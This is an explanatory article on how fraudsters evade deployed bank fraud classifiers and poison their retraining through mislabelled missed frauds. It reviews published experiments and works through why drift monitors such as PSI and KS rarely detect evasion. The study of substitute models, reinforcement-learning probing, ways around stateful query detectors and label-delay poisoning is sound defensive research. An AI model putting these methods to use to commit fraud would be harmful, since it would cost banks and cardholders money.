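# Evasion and poisoning attacks on deployed fraud classifiers: what monitoring can and cannot see

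## What are evasion and poisoning, and why do fraud labels arrive late?

Banks, card issuers and online merchants use machine-learning classifiers to find the few fraudulent payments among a very large number of ordinary ones. A fraud classifier is a statistical model that takes the details of a transaction and returns a score estimating how likely it is to be fraud. The operator trains the model on past transactions that it knows, or believes, to be fraudulent or legitimate, and from time to time replaces it with a version trained on newer data.

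Fraudsters can attack this arrangement through evasion, which means disguising a payment so that the current model passes it, or through poisoning, which means corrupting the data that the next model will learn from. To notice either attack, the operator has to find out which of its past decisions were wrong, which can take months in fraud detection.

### From transaction to training example

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. A payment request contains only the merchant, the cardholder, the amount, the date and the time. The terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and a few if-then rules block obvious frauds. The system authorises the rest and then adds features computed from the card's history, such as average weekly spending, the number of purchases that day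 and the location of the last one. This history is needed to tell whether a large purchase of electronics, for example, is routine or very unusual for that cardholder.

The classifier turns each transaction's features into a score. The highest-scoring transactions become alerts, up to the number investigators can check in a day. Investigators phone the cardholder, decide whether the payment was genuine, and record that decision as a label. They usually look at the card's other recent payments too, so one alert can produce several labels. The labels go into the training set, and the operator typically retrains the model at the end of the day.

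Some operators act without waiting for an investigator. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), from the travel site Booking.com, describes a decision system that can also ask the user for more verification or block a purchase outright. Blocking prevents the loss, but nobody then learns whether the purchase was fraud.

Recall and precision summarise how well the classifier does. Recall is the share of frauds that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged transactions that turn out to be fraud.

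### What the attacker touches

The division between the two attacks goes back to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), whose running example in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* was a system for detecting network intrusions. They called an attack "causative" if it alters training through influence over the training data, and "exploratory" if it only probes the finished model for weaknesses. They also distinguished integrity attacks, which get a bad event classified as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false alarms and missed detections that the operator gives up on the system. Most fraudsters presumably want integrity attacks, though a flood of false alarms would also help them, since investigators can check only a limited number.

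"Poisoning" has since replaced "causative", which *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* explains as manipulation of training data. "Exploratory" is broader than "evasion", because it also covers probing that only gathers information. The current reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens at the training stage, when the attacker controls some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. In evasion, which happens at the deployment stage, the attacker can change only the trained model's inputs.

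For a fraud classifier this gives two working definitions:

- **Evasion** is shaping an input so that a deployed, unchanged classifier gives it the wrong label.
- **Poisoning** is influencing training data or labels so that the next trained model makes errors the attacker wants.

The NIST taxonomy also describes clean-label poisoning and backdoor attacks. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker plants training examples but does not control their labels, so a check for wrong labels may find nothing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses training data to teach the model a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, and later submits inputs with that pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and live inputs.

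Researchers disagree about how realistic poisoning is for payment fraud. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) think it is extremely hard because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter given the huge number a production system handles each day. They therefore concentrate on evasion. Their argument about volume is reasonable up to a point, but their argument about access is weaker. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, authorised payments routinely enter the training set, so a fraudster can add data to it by making a payment that is authorised.

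### Distributions, drift and how to measure them

Write X for the features of a transaction and Y for the truth about it, fraud or legitimate. The input distribution, P(X), describes how often each kind of transaction occurs, whether or not it is fraud. The concept, P(Y|X), is the probability that a transaction with given features is fraud. The overall fraud rate is P(Y). Drift is any change over time in one of these, and the literature names three kinds:

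- **Covariate drift** is a change in P(X). In December people buy more gifts online, but a given kind of purchase is as risky as before.
- **Real concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X). Small petrol-station payments used to be harmless, and now thieves use them to test stolen cards.
- **Prior probability shift** is a change in P(Y). Fraud becomes more common while looking much as it always did.

The fraud rate is the sum of P(Y|X) times P(X) over all kinds of transaction, so it can change only if P(Y|X), P(X), or both change.

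Anyone with the transaction log can estimate P(X) on the same day, but estimating P(Y|X) requires labels. Tax and colleagues point out that until labels arrive, a change in P(Y|X) is detectable only if the inputs change too. This limits what any label-free monitor, meaning a check that uses only inputs and model scores, can detect.

The usual label-free monitor is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature, or the score itself, into bins and compares the share of transactions in each bin now, pᵢ, with the share in a reference period, qᵢ:

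PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin never cancels a fall in another. Suppose small, medium and large payments went from 50%, 30% and 20% of the total last year to 40%, 30% and 30% now. The PSI is then about 0.06. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes the index as a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It gives the common rule of thumb that a change is very slight below 0.1, minor from 0.1 to 0.2, and significant above 0.2. By that rule, the ten-point move from small payments to large ones is a very slight change.

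du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call the PSI something of an industry standard in credit scoring, but find such thresholds hard to justify statistically. (Another version of the rule puts the upper line at 0.25.) Formal significance tests have trouble of their own with a bank's sample sizes, since with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. They also warn against watching only the average prediction, because two features can shift in ways that offset each other and leave the average where it was. And no stability measure explains why a distribution moved.

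An older alternative is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. It compares the two cumulative distributions, F, and takes the largest gap between them:

KS = maxₓ |F_now(x) − F_reference(x)|

The KS distance runs from 0 to 1 and needs no bins, so it avoids one defect of the PSI, which becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one period and occupied in the other. In the payment example, the KS distance measured at the bin edges is 0.10.

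### How the truth about one transaction arrives

Suppose that on 3 March someone uses a stolen card number to buy headphones for 180 dollars.

If a transaction scores high, an investigator reviews it and finds out fairly soon whether it was fraud. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) used a real detection system to measure the time from the first fraud on a card to the card being blocked. About 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour, about 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days.

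A payment with a low score goes through without anyone looking at it, but its record still gets a label. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the transaction database behind Microsoft's online sales, where a field called "FraudFlag" starts as "False" and changes to "True" only if there is a chargeback, which returns the money to the cardholder through the issuing bank. In the card system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a payment that nobody disputes within a set number of days, for example a month, counts as genuine and enters the training set with that label. An assumed-legitimate label is a "legitimate" label given to a transaction only because nobody has yet reported it as fraud.

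The fraud label therefore depends on the cardholder. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that a chargeback request usually arrives after nearly a month. It adds that some cardholders never notice the fraud, and that some chargebacks are unrelated to fraud, such as those for poor goods.

Deadlines put a rough limit on the wait. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. To avoid liability for later transfers, a consumer must report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If the headphones appear on a statement sent on 31 March, the 60 days end on 30 May, 88 days after the purchase. The rule does not forbid reports after the deadline. Consumer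 Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that banks must also allow a reasonable extension for extenuating circumstances such as a hospital stay or long travel.

Card networks set their own time limits for disputes. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024), the documentation for a product that banks use to process disputes, lists 120 calendar days for Visa's fraud categories. Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*, from a company that handles disputes for merchants, also gives 120 days as the maximum in most situations. The limit falls on 1 July if counted from the purchase. Non-fraud disputes can come later. When goods never arrive because the merchant went bankrupt, Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* counts the 120 days from the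 last expected delivery date.

The label delay is the time between a decision and reliable information on whether it was right. Caught fraud gets its label in days, while missed fraud gets one in weeks or months, if ever. Hardly anyone confirms that a genuine payment was genuine, so it usually gets its label when a waiting period ends. The difference between caught and missed fraud explains most of the apparent disagreement between published figures. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud, whereas *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) has fraud labels arriving quickly and the labels of genuine payments arriving only after a fixed period.

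This unevenness does more harm than a uniform delay would. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a performance estimate is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and the true label, but it is biased if what the operator observes depends on either. Fraud detection falls into the second case because the model's own score determines which payments are investigated promptly.

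### An invented issuer

This example uses invented round numbers to show the size of the bias. An issuer handles 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 2,000 are fraud. Its classifier flags 3,000 transactions, of which 1,500 are fraud, and misses the other 500 frauds. True recall is 75% and precision is 50%. Investigators settle all the alerts within days. The reporting curve for the missed frauds is the share reported by each day after the transaction. Here it reaches 40% by day 30, 70% by day 60 and 95% by day 120.

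| Days after the transaction | Missed frauds reported | Missed frauds still labelled legitimate | Recall according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 300 | 88% |
| 60 | 350 | 150 | 81% |
| 120 | 475 | 25 | 76% |

Recall calculated from the records is 100% before the first dispute comes in, then falls for four months even though the model's actual performance stays the same. Late disputes don't affect precision this way, because it depends only on the alerts.

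In the table's example, if the issuer trains on transactions as soon as they are 30 days old, 300 of the month's 2,000 frauds enter the training set labelled as legitimate, even if no attacker has tampered with the data. If it waits 120 days, the labels are nearly all correct, but the newest fraud in the training set is four months old. Li and colleagues describe the same dilemma at Microsoft, where ignoring recent data left decisions out of date and using it risked making them wrong.

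The blind period is the stretch of recent decisions for which most labels have not yet arrived. For this issuer's missed frauds, it lasts between one and two months.

An operator can pay to shorten the wait for labels by drawing a random audit sample of approved transactions and investigating them all, whatever their scores. Tax and colleagues mention a more expensive option, a control group of payments that the system always approves, knowingly letting some fraud through. An operator can also keep a trusted set of labelled examples whose origin and labels it has checked, and exclude them from automatic retraining. Barreno and colleagues proposed something similar, testing each newly trained model on a special set of known intrusions.

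### Governance, and a claim to test

Governance here means settling who must know how the classifier is performing, who decides whether to keep, retrain or withdraw it and on what evidence, and who answers for that decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, has in mind model risk officers, compliance teams and the committees that oversee operations. They seldom look at transactions themselves. If the hypothetical issuer's committee meets on 30 April to judge the model's performance in March, the March transactions will be 30 to 60 days old, and the committee will see a recall of between 81% and 88% when the true figure is 75%.

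Solozobov argues that the two attacks damage this evidence in different ways. Evasion, on this account, leaves the feature distribution P(X) unchanged while fraud patterns change, because fraudsters match their payments to legitimate behaviour. Comparisons of feature distributions therefore look normal even though the model no longer separates fraud from legitimate payments. Poisoning corrupts what the model learns. Because labels arrive late, the operator may retrain on poisoned data before anyone discovers it, and the evidence of the damage is in "the very labels that would normally serve as ground truth". Solozobov concludes that monitoring alone cannot solve either problem.

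The contrast may well be roughly right, but it needs testing. Solozobov states it as a definition and cites no measurements of real fraudsters, and the drift in the paper's experiments is artificial. The claim about poisoning is hard to reconcile with clean-label attacks, in which every label can be correct. On evasion, Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters control a transaction's features only indirectly, through what the platform lets them do, and that new attacks tend to produce feature values unlike those of earlier ones. It is also unclear how strictly to take "preserve". No label-free monitor can detect an attack that leaves the input distribution completely unchanged, but one that tracks the right part of the data might detect a very slight change.

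## How does evasion work, and does it leave the input distribution unchanged?

Solozobov's account assumes that fraudsters can copy legitimate customers so closely that the inputs as a whole look the same as before. How close they can get depends on what they know about those customers and on which details of a payment they can choose.

### Finding a payment that will pass

To evade a classifier, a fraudster needs a rough idea of what it treats as normal, and then has to make payments that fit. One way to learn this is to train a substitute model on similar data, try out candidate payments on it, and submit only those it passes. This can work because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, a property researchers call transferability. The other way is probing, or submitting payments to the real system and noting which ones go through.

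In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe an attacker who first probes the classifier to find inputs it accepts, then submits many variations on them. Lunghi and colleagues sketch how fraudsters might do this with payment cards, using compromised cards to learn what the model accepts and having some of them blocked in the process.

An attacker who works on a substitute model sends the bank nothing until the real fraud begins, but needs the kind of data set that banks guard carefully. An attacker who probes the deployed classifier doesn't need that data, but the bank's transaction log records every attempt.

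Operators seem to take this kind of adaptation for granted. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a fraud detection method developed at Amazon and assumes that fraudsters "will change their behavior, according to our past decisions". This is a design assumption, so it isn't evidence of how often fraudsters adapt.

### Why payments are not like pictures

Most research on evasion has used images. An attacker changes some pixels slightly, so that a person sees the same picture but the model gives it a different label. The pixels are the model's input, and the attacker can set every one of them.

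A fraudster can set much less of the input. The thief who bought the headphones in the earlier example chose the amount and the time, but could neither see nor directly change the card's history, on which many of the classifier's features depend. An attack designed for images might compute that the payment would pass if the card had already been used for four purchases that day. The thief would then have to find real payments that produce those feature values. Sometimes none exist, because the features depend on each other. For example, a card can't have zero purchases and 300 dollars of spending on the same day.

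Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraudulent payment needn't look normal to a person, which helps the fraudster, because investigators see only the few payments that the system finds most suspicious. But they note that a fraudster cannot practise first and attack later. Each probe is a live fraud on a card that the bank may block, so the fraudster has to balance learning to evade the system against stealing money from the first payment onward.

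### Six detectors and a substitute model

The best-known experiment on bank data, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), used two sets of real online banking transactions from one banking group. One covered January 2012 to August 2013, the other October 2014 to February 2015, and each had roughly 500,000 transactions by more than 50,000 customers. The bank had removed known fraud, so the researchers worked with its experts to add synthetic frauds, which made up about 1% of transactions. They then trained six detectors on the result, including Banksealer, the system the bank was using.

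The simulated attacker trained a substitute model, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). The attacker had a month of each victim's past transactions, which in practice would require malware or stolen login details. The attacker used these and the substitute to pick the timing of each fraudulent transfer. The amounts followed one of three plans: twenty transfers of €2,500, ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000. If the substitute classed a planned transfer as fraud, the attacker dropped it. The bank flagged the most suspicious 1% of transactions, assumed to be about as many as its staff could check.

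Carminati and colleagues repeated this with four levels of knowledge:

- **Black box:** the attacker has only an old data set and the victim's recent history.
- **Black box with data:** the attacker has the same training data as the bank.
- **Grey box:** the attacker doesn't have the bank's training data but knows how it calculates its features.
- **White box:** the attacker knows everything, including the trained model.

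The evasion rate is the share of submitted frauds that pass. Carminati and colleagues summarise their results as 60% to 100%, depending on the detector, though some individual results are as low as 45%. The table gives the black-box results, with ranges across the three plans. The second column comes from the detectors' recall on synthetic fraud that was not designed to evade them.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive frauds missed | Victims whose attack the bank detected |
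|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (model plus analyst feedback) | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 88% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The evasion rates are hard to interpret without the second column. Evasion made an enormous difference to the random forest, which had missed almost nothing before. For Banksealer it made hardly any, because the system was already missing most of the synthetic fraud. (The researchers had left its settings as the bank's analysts chose them, and those mainly targeted payments from abroad.)

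The last column matters more to a fraudster. Most evasive transfers got past the random forest, but the attacker attempted several per victim, and the bank usually caught at least one. In the plan with twenty small transfers, the attacker stole about €650,000 of an attempted €4 million against the random forest, compared with €2.3 million against logistic regression.

Knowing more about the detector helped the attacker little until that knowledge was complete. Against the neural network, evasion rates for the three plans were 85%, 89% and 88% with a black box, and 88%, 85% and 93% with a grey box. With a white box, the attacker could predict the detector's output exactly and was never caught, but had to drop many planned transfers.

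These results come from tests that used synthetic frauds, data from a single bank, and detectors that weren't retrained during the attack. Carminati and colleagues think the method would be hard to use in practice, because an attacker would need a bank's data and would run a considerable risk of prosecution.

### What newer studies change

*FRAUD-RLA* describes an attack that needs no data set. Lunghi and colleagues assume that the fraudster knows how the operator calculates its features but has neither the trained model nor the customer's history. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program sets the features that the fraudster controls, submits the payment, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't.

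On simulated card payments, the results depended heavily on the type of model. Lunghi and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network that caught ordinary fraud about equally well, with recall of 82% and 81%. They hid all features based on customer and terminal history from the attacker. The neural network missed 80% of the attacker's first 300 frauds and 97% of the first 4,000. The random forest missed 24% and 28%, so the attack learned very little against it.

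Both classifiers were trained on data that the researchers had balanced to contain as much fraud as legitimate activity, so they differ from a model trained where fraud is one payment in 500. The 4,000 attempts are also twice the monthly fraud at the invented issuer of the previous section, and about 2,900 of them would have failed against the random forest. Although an attacker no longer needs stolen data, they may need thousands of cards.

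The success of an evasion attack depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to change. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked a logistic regression model trained on 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, and recall fell from 92% to 56%. The data's publishers had anonymised it by replacing most features with mathematical combinations of the originals, and the attack shifted 28 of these combinations directly, each by about 2.2 units. It also changed the transaction amount, from 19.73 to 17.53 in the paper's printed example. A fraudster can change the amount but has no way to set the other 28 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but not whether anyone could exploit that with a card.

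Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much an attacker's freedom to alter records matters. They attacked neural networks on four public data sets and counted the altered records that changed the model's answer and remained valid. On IEEE-CIS, a data set of online payments, an unrestricted attack severely damaged the model's ability to rank fraud above legitimate payments, but every altered record was impossible, with a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard, for instance. When the attack had to repair its records as it ran, an average of 93.7 valid records changed the model's answer. When it was also limited to fields that a fraudster plausibly controls, the average fell to 4.3.

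For loan applications, the same restrictions had the opposite effect. Discarding invalid records left 3.7 successes, whereas building the rules into the attack produced 2,071, and limiting it to the applicant's own fields produced 2,832. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that loan applicants supply many of the facts the model relies on, while the model for online payments relies more on data the fraudster cannot change. Loan default isn't payment fraud, and the study allowed only small steps in standardised features, without estimating what they would cost in money. Even so, the comparison suggests that a general evasion rate for "fraud classifiers" means little without a list of the fields the attacker could set.

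None of these studies observed real fraudsters, but *FRAUD-RLA* offers a little evidence that most don't closely imitate their victims. In the earlier research it cites, the cardholder's past behavior didn't seem to influence how most fraudsters first used a stolen card. They may well aim for payments that look ordinary in general, but this is a weaker disguise than matching each victim's habits.

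### The records that probing leaves

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that evasion research makes the attacker's task too easy, often by assuming free access to the model and skipping the reconnaissance a real attacker would need. That reconnaissance, they argue, stands out sharply from normal use, and they call it a necessary step in every evasion attack. If reconnaissance means probing the target, this claim is too strong, because the attacker in the 2020 bank experiment never probed it. But that attacker needed a leaked data set and access to customers' accounts, either of which would point to a security failure that the bank has other ways to notice.

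Card testing is the most visible activity of this kind in payments. Criminals who buy a list of stolen cards don't know which ones still work, so they run automated small payments to find out. *How Stripe responded to a wave of card testing attacks* describes a surge between February and August 2022, in which merchants received millions of payments of little or no value. At the peak, Stripe, a payment processor, was blocking more than 20 million attempts a day. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines enumeration, a related practice, as automated testing to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date.

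Both practices leave records much like those of probing, with many attempts, small amounts and frequent refusals. A payment that goes through also shows that the fraud model accepted it. But neither practice is mainly an attempt to study the model. A card tester, for example, wants to know whether the card works.

These records are useful to an operator, partly because they can come long before the loss. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) examined stolen accounts from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of them to enumeration attacks at least twelve months earlier. Criminals let the cards age before selling them. An issuer that knew which cards had been tested could watch or replace them in the meantime.

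However, seeing the pattern may require more than one company's data. Visa also describes attackers who spread their tests thinly across merchants worldwide to avoid triggering any merchant's rate limits. This activity is visible only across the whole network. Labels are also scarce. Stripe had to develop its own method of labelling card tests because the card networks don't supply those labels.

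Detection of card testing has improved since then. Stripe announced in May 2025 that a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a podcast episode with Stripe's Emily Sands, gives the same improvement as a rise from 59% to 97%. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) reports that losses from enumeration in the second half of 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier, even though Visa blocked 13% more distinct attacks. Both companies report improvement, but they are describing their own products.

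Attackers who probe the model itself have proved harder to detect. An attacker searching for the edge of what a model accepts tends to submit many inputs that differ only slightly. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing recent queries and reacting when a new one is too similar to an earlier one. Several systems built on this idea stopped nearly all the attacks their designers tried. However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who adapt to the detector could raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

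A stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this trade-off is fundamental to the approach. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, ease it by also checking whether each query depends on the model's previous answer. An attacker uses that answer to choose the next query, but innocent queries can be similar without any such dependence, as with frames from a security camera. With this check, their detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. It also remained effective against the adaptive attack that had defeated previous detectors.

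All of that work on similar queries concerns images, apart from one malware detector that Feng and colleagues included. Payments are probably a harder case, because genuine customers constantly make similar payments, such as weekly supermarket shops and monthly subscriptions, while a fraudster can use a different card for each probe. A false-alarm rate of 6% would also be too high. It would produce 6,000 alarms from the payment histories of 100,000 honest cardholders, twice as many as the invented issuer's investigators handle in a month.

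### How far evasion can move P(X)

A flood of card tests changes the mix of payments, but Solozobov's claim is about the disguised fraud itself. We can test that claim with simple arithmetic.

Let L be the distribution of legitimate payments, F the distribution of fraudulent ones, and π the share of payments that are fraud. The input distribution is a mixture of the two:

P = (1 − π)L + πF

Now suppose that fraudsters adopt a new disguise, which turns F into F′, while legitimate customers behave as before and the fraud rate stays the same. Sethi and Kantardzic treat this as the defining feature of adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes. The legitimate part then cancels out of the difference:

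P′ − P = π(F′ − F)

Evasion therefore cannot leave P(X) exactly unchanged. If P(X) stayed the same, the right-hand side would be zero, so F would not have changed and there would be no new disguise. Even fraud that perfectly imitates legitimate payments changes P(X), because it no longer appears where the old fraud did.

Extra fraud could leave the input distribution unchanged if it replaced genuine payments and matched them in every feature. The closest real case may be a Trojan that hijacks a customer's own bank transfer, one of the schemes that Carminati and colleagues simulated. The payment comes from the victim's own device and session, but the money still goes to an account the victim has never paid before, and the detectors in that study had a feature for new recipients.

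The looser claim, that evasion leaves the input distribution nearly unchanged, is much more defensible. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of transactions. Since this distance cannot exceed 1 and evasion changes only the fraudulent share π of transactions, the distance between P and P′ cannot exceed π. The KS distance is never larger than the total variation distance, so the same limit applies to the KS distance for any single feature and for the model's score, which the model computes from the features. If the better disguise attracts more fraud, the limit becomes the new, higher fraud rate.

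At the invented issuer, π is 0.002. To call a KS distance significant at the 5% level when comparing two windows of n transactions each, an analyst needs it to exceed about

1.358 × √(2/n)

which is the gap that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. Setting this equal to 0.002 gives n ≈ 920,000. The issuer would have to compare nearly a month of transactions with another month before even the largest possible shift reached the critical value. If it compared single days, with about 33,000 transactions each, the critical value would be about five times the largest possible shift.

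Real attacks would usually move the distribution less than that. Suppose fraudsters alter 500 of the issuer's 2,000 monthly frauds so that the classifier now passes them. Recall drops from 75% to 50%, a serious loss for the issuer, but P(X) moves by at most 0.0005. Each window would then need almost 15 million transactions, or about fifteen months of business, to detect the shift.

The PSI gives a similar picture. Take ten bins with 10% of transactions each, and move all of the fraud from one bin to another. The first bin falls to 9.8% and the second rises to 10.2%:

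PSI = 0.002 × ln(10.2/9.8) ≈ 0.00008

The usual threshold for even a minor change is 0.1, over a thousand times higher. The next table repeats both calculations for other fraud rates, taken from three of the data sets in *FraudBench*.

| Data | Fraud rate (π), also the largest KS shift | Transactions needed in each window | PSI if all fraud changes bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments, 2013 | 0.0017 | 1,280,000 | 0.00006 |
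| Invented issuer | 0.002 | 920,000 | 0.00008 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.006 | 102,000 | 0.0007 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.035 | 3,000 | 0.026 |

A lower PSI threshold would not solve the problem, because honest customers' behavior also changes from month to month. With windows of 920,000 transactions, sampling noise produces a PSI of only about 0.00002 on average, so 0.00008 would stand out from the noise. But if a public holiday or a sale moved one legitimate payment in 500 from one bin to another, the PSI would be just as high. More data would reduce the sampling noise but not these changes in behavior.

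So evasion normally changes P(X), but too little to be noticed by monitoring the whole distribution. Solozobov's practical conclusion that comparisons of feature distributions look normal during an evasion attack is mostly right, though the stated reason is not.

### When the change becomes visible

Evasion is easiest to see in the input distribution when fraud is common. At the 3.5% fraud rate of the online payments data, a KS test could detect a complete change in the fraud's feature values with about 3,000 transactions in each window. The PSI is much less sensitive. Moving the fraud between two equal bins would give a PSI of 0.1 only if fraud made up about 6.5% of all transactions, and 0.2 only if it made up over 8%. According to figures cited by Carminati and colleagues, bank data typically contains between 0.1% and 1% fraud, so few issuers will detect evasion this way.

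Fraud can be common in one part of the business even if it is rare overall. Suppose that half of the issuer's monthly fraud, 1,000 payments, falls among 20,000 payments to first-time recipients. Within that segment π is 5%, so a change in how fraudsters disguise their payments could move the distribution by up to 0.05, nearly four times the critical value for windows of that size. A segment works best if it is defined by something fraudsters can't easily change, such as the new recipient account in the bank experiment. However, an operator who tests 200 segments at the 5% significance level should expect about ten false alarms in each round, even if nothing has changed.

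Evasion can also make fraud easier to detect if it gives fraudulent payments an unusual combination of features. Suppose that only 100 of a million payments normally have some combination, and that all 2,000 fraudulent payments then come to have it. The count rises to 2,100, which anyone monitoring that combination would notice at once. The PSI would still be only about 0.006, because it weights a bin's growth by the share of all transactions involved. Fok and colleagues suggest a similar limit on attacks on the model's inputs, since large changes may push fraud so far from its usual range that an anomaly detector could find it. Sethi and Kantardzic warn, though, that an attacker may also try to evade the drift detector.

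The calculation also treats L as fixed, but a fraud changes the spending totals and purchase counts that the operator calculates for the victim's later, genuine payments. If the bank doesn't block the card, one fraud can slightly alter the features of a dozen legitimate transactions over the following month. P(X) could then move by more than π, although most of the movement would appear in legitimate records.

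## How does poisoning enter a model through late labels?

A disguised fraud that gets past the classifier stays in the transaction log, usually labeled "legitimate", and the next model is trained on it. Anyone who can commit fraud can poison a classifier this way, without direct access to the bank's training data. Other poisoning methods need more access or more preparation, and they differ mainly in who decides each record's label.

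| Route | Who sets the label | Is the label true? | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | The operator, by default | No, until someone reports the fraud | Frauds that pass |
| False reports | A customer or user | No | Accounts whose reports count |
| Crafted examples | The operator | Yes | Real transactions with chosen features |
| Tampering | The attacker | Usually not | Access to the data or the training pipeline |

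### A missed fraud becomes a legitimate example

How much a missed fraud distorts the next model depends on how many frauds of the same kind the classifier catches and how quickly customers report the rest.

Take all the frauds of one kind. Let c be the share that the classifier flags, and r(t) the reporting curve for the rest. Once investigators have dealt with the alerts, the share of these frauds with the right label after t days is

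c + (1 − c) × r(t)

If no genuine payment is falsely labelled as fraud, a model trained before all the fraud labels arrive learns roughly the true probability of fraud, P(Y|X), multiplied by the share of fraud labelled by then.

For the invented issuer as a whole, c is 0.75 and r(30) is 0.4, so after 30 days the records show 85% of the month's frauds, or 1,700 of 2,000. Suppose that 500 frauds use a disguise the classifier never flags, and that 10,000 genuine payments look just like them. The true fraud probability for a payment of this kind is 4.8%. But c is 0 for these payments, so after 30 days the records show only 200 of the 500 frauds, and the next model learns a probability of 1.9%.

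The new model may be better or worse than the old one, depending on the old model's risk estimate. If the old estimate was 3%, retraining has lowered it, and more frauds of this kind will pass and receive false labels. If it was 0.5%, retraining has helped, because the 200 reports raised the estimate. The worst case is a fraud that nobody reports, because r(t) stays at 0 and every success adds another training example that labels such a payment as safe.

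A false label can also affect several models before anyone corrects it. If an operator retrains every two weeks on all its data, it may have trained four models with a missed fraud labeled as legitimate by the time the customer reports the fraud on day 60.

A fraudster can poison the model this way without intending to. A thief who makes one purchase and disappears leaves the same false label as someone who plans to return after the next retraining.

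### Thirty victims and six detectors

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested what happens when the attacker does come back. Some of them had worked on the 2020 bank experiment in the previous section, and they again used transfers from an Italian bank. The detectors used about 476,000 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were fraud, most of them synthetic because the bank had few real cases.

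The simulated attacker had infected the devices of 30 customers, and could see their past transfers and make new ones in their name. The attacker chose the number, timing and amount of these transfers, but could not influence their labels. Before submitting a transfer, the attacker checked it against a substitute model trained on the bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013. If the substitute classed it as fraud, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again, or gave up once the amount was too small to be worth stealing. When the attacker had limited knowledge of the bank's system, the substitute rejected about nine in ten candidate transfers.

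The bank's detector then judged the remaining transfers. If it flagged one, the bank protected that customer and the attacker could take nothing more from the account. If the transfer passed, it joined the training data as legitimate. The bank retrained every week or every two weeks, and the attacker kept returning with larger sums. The simulation covered eight weeks, and the results for each setting were averages of three runs. The attackers ranged from conservative to greedy in how fast they raised the amounts.

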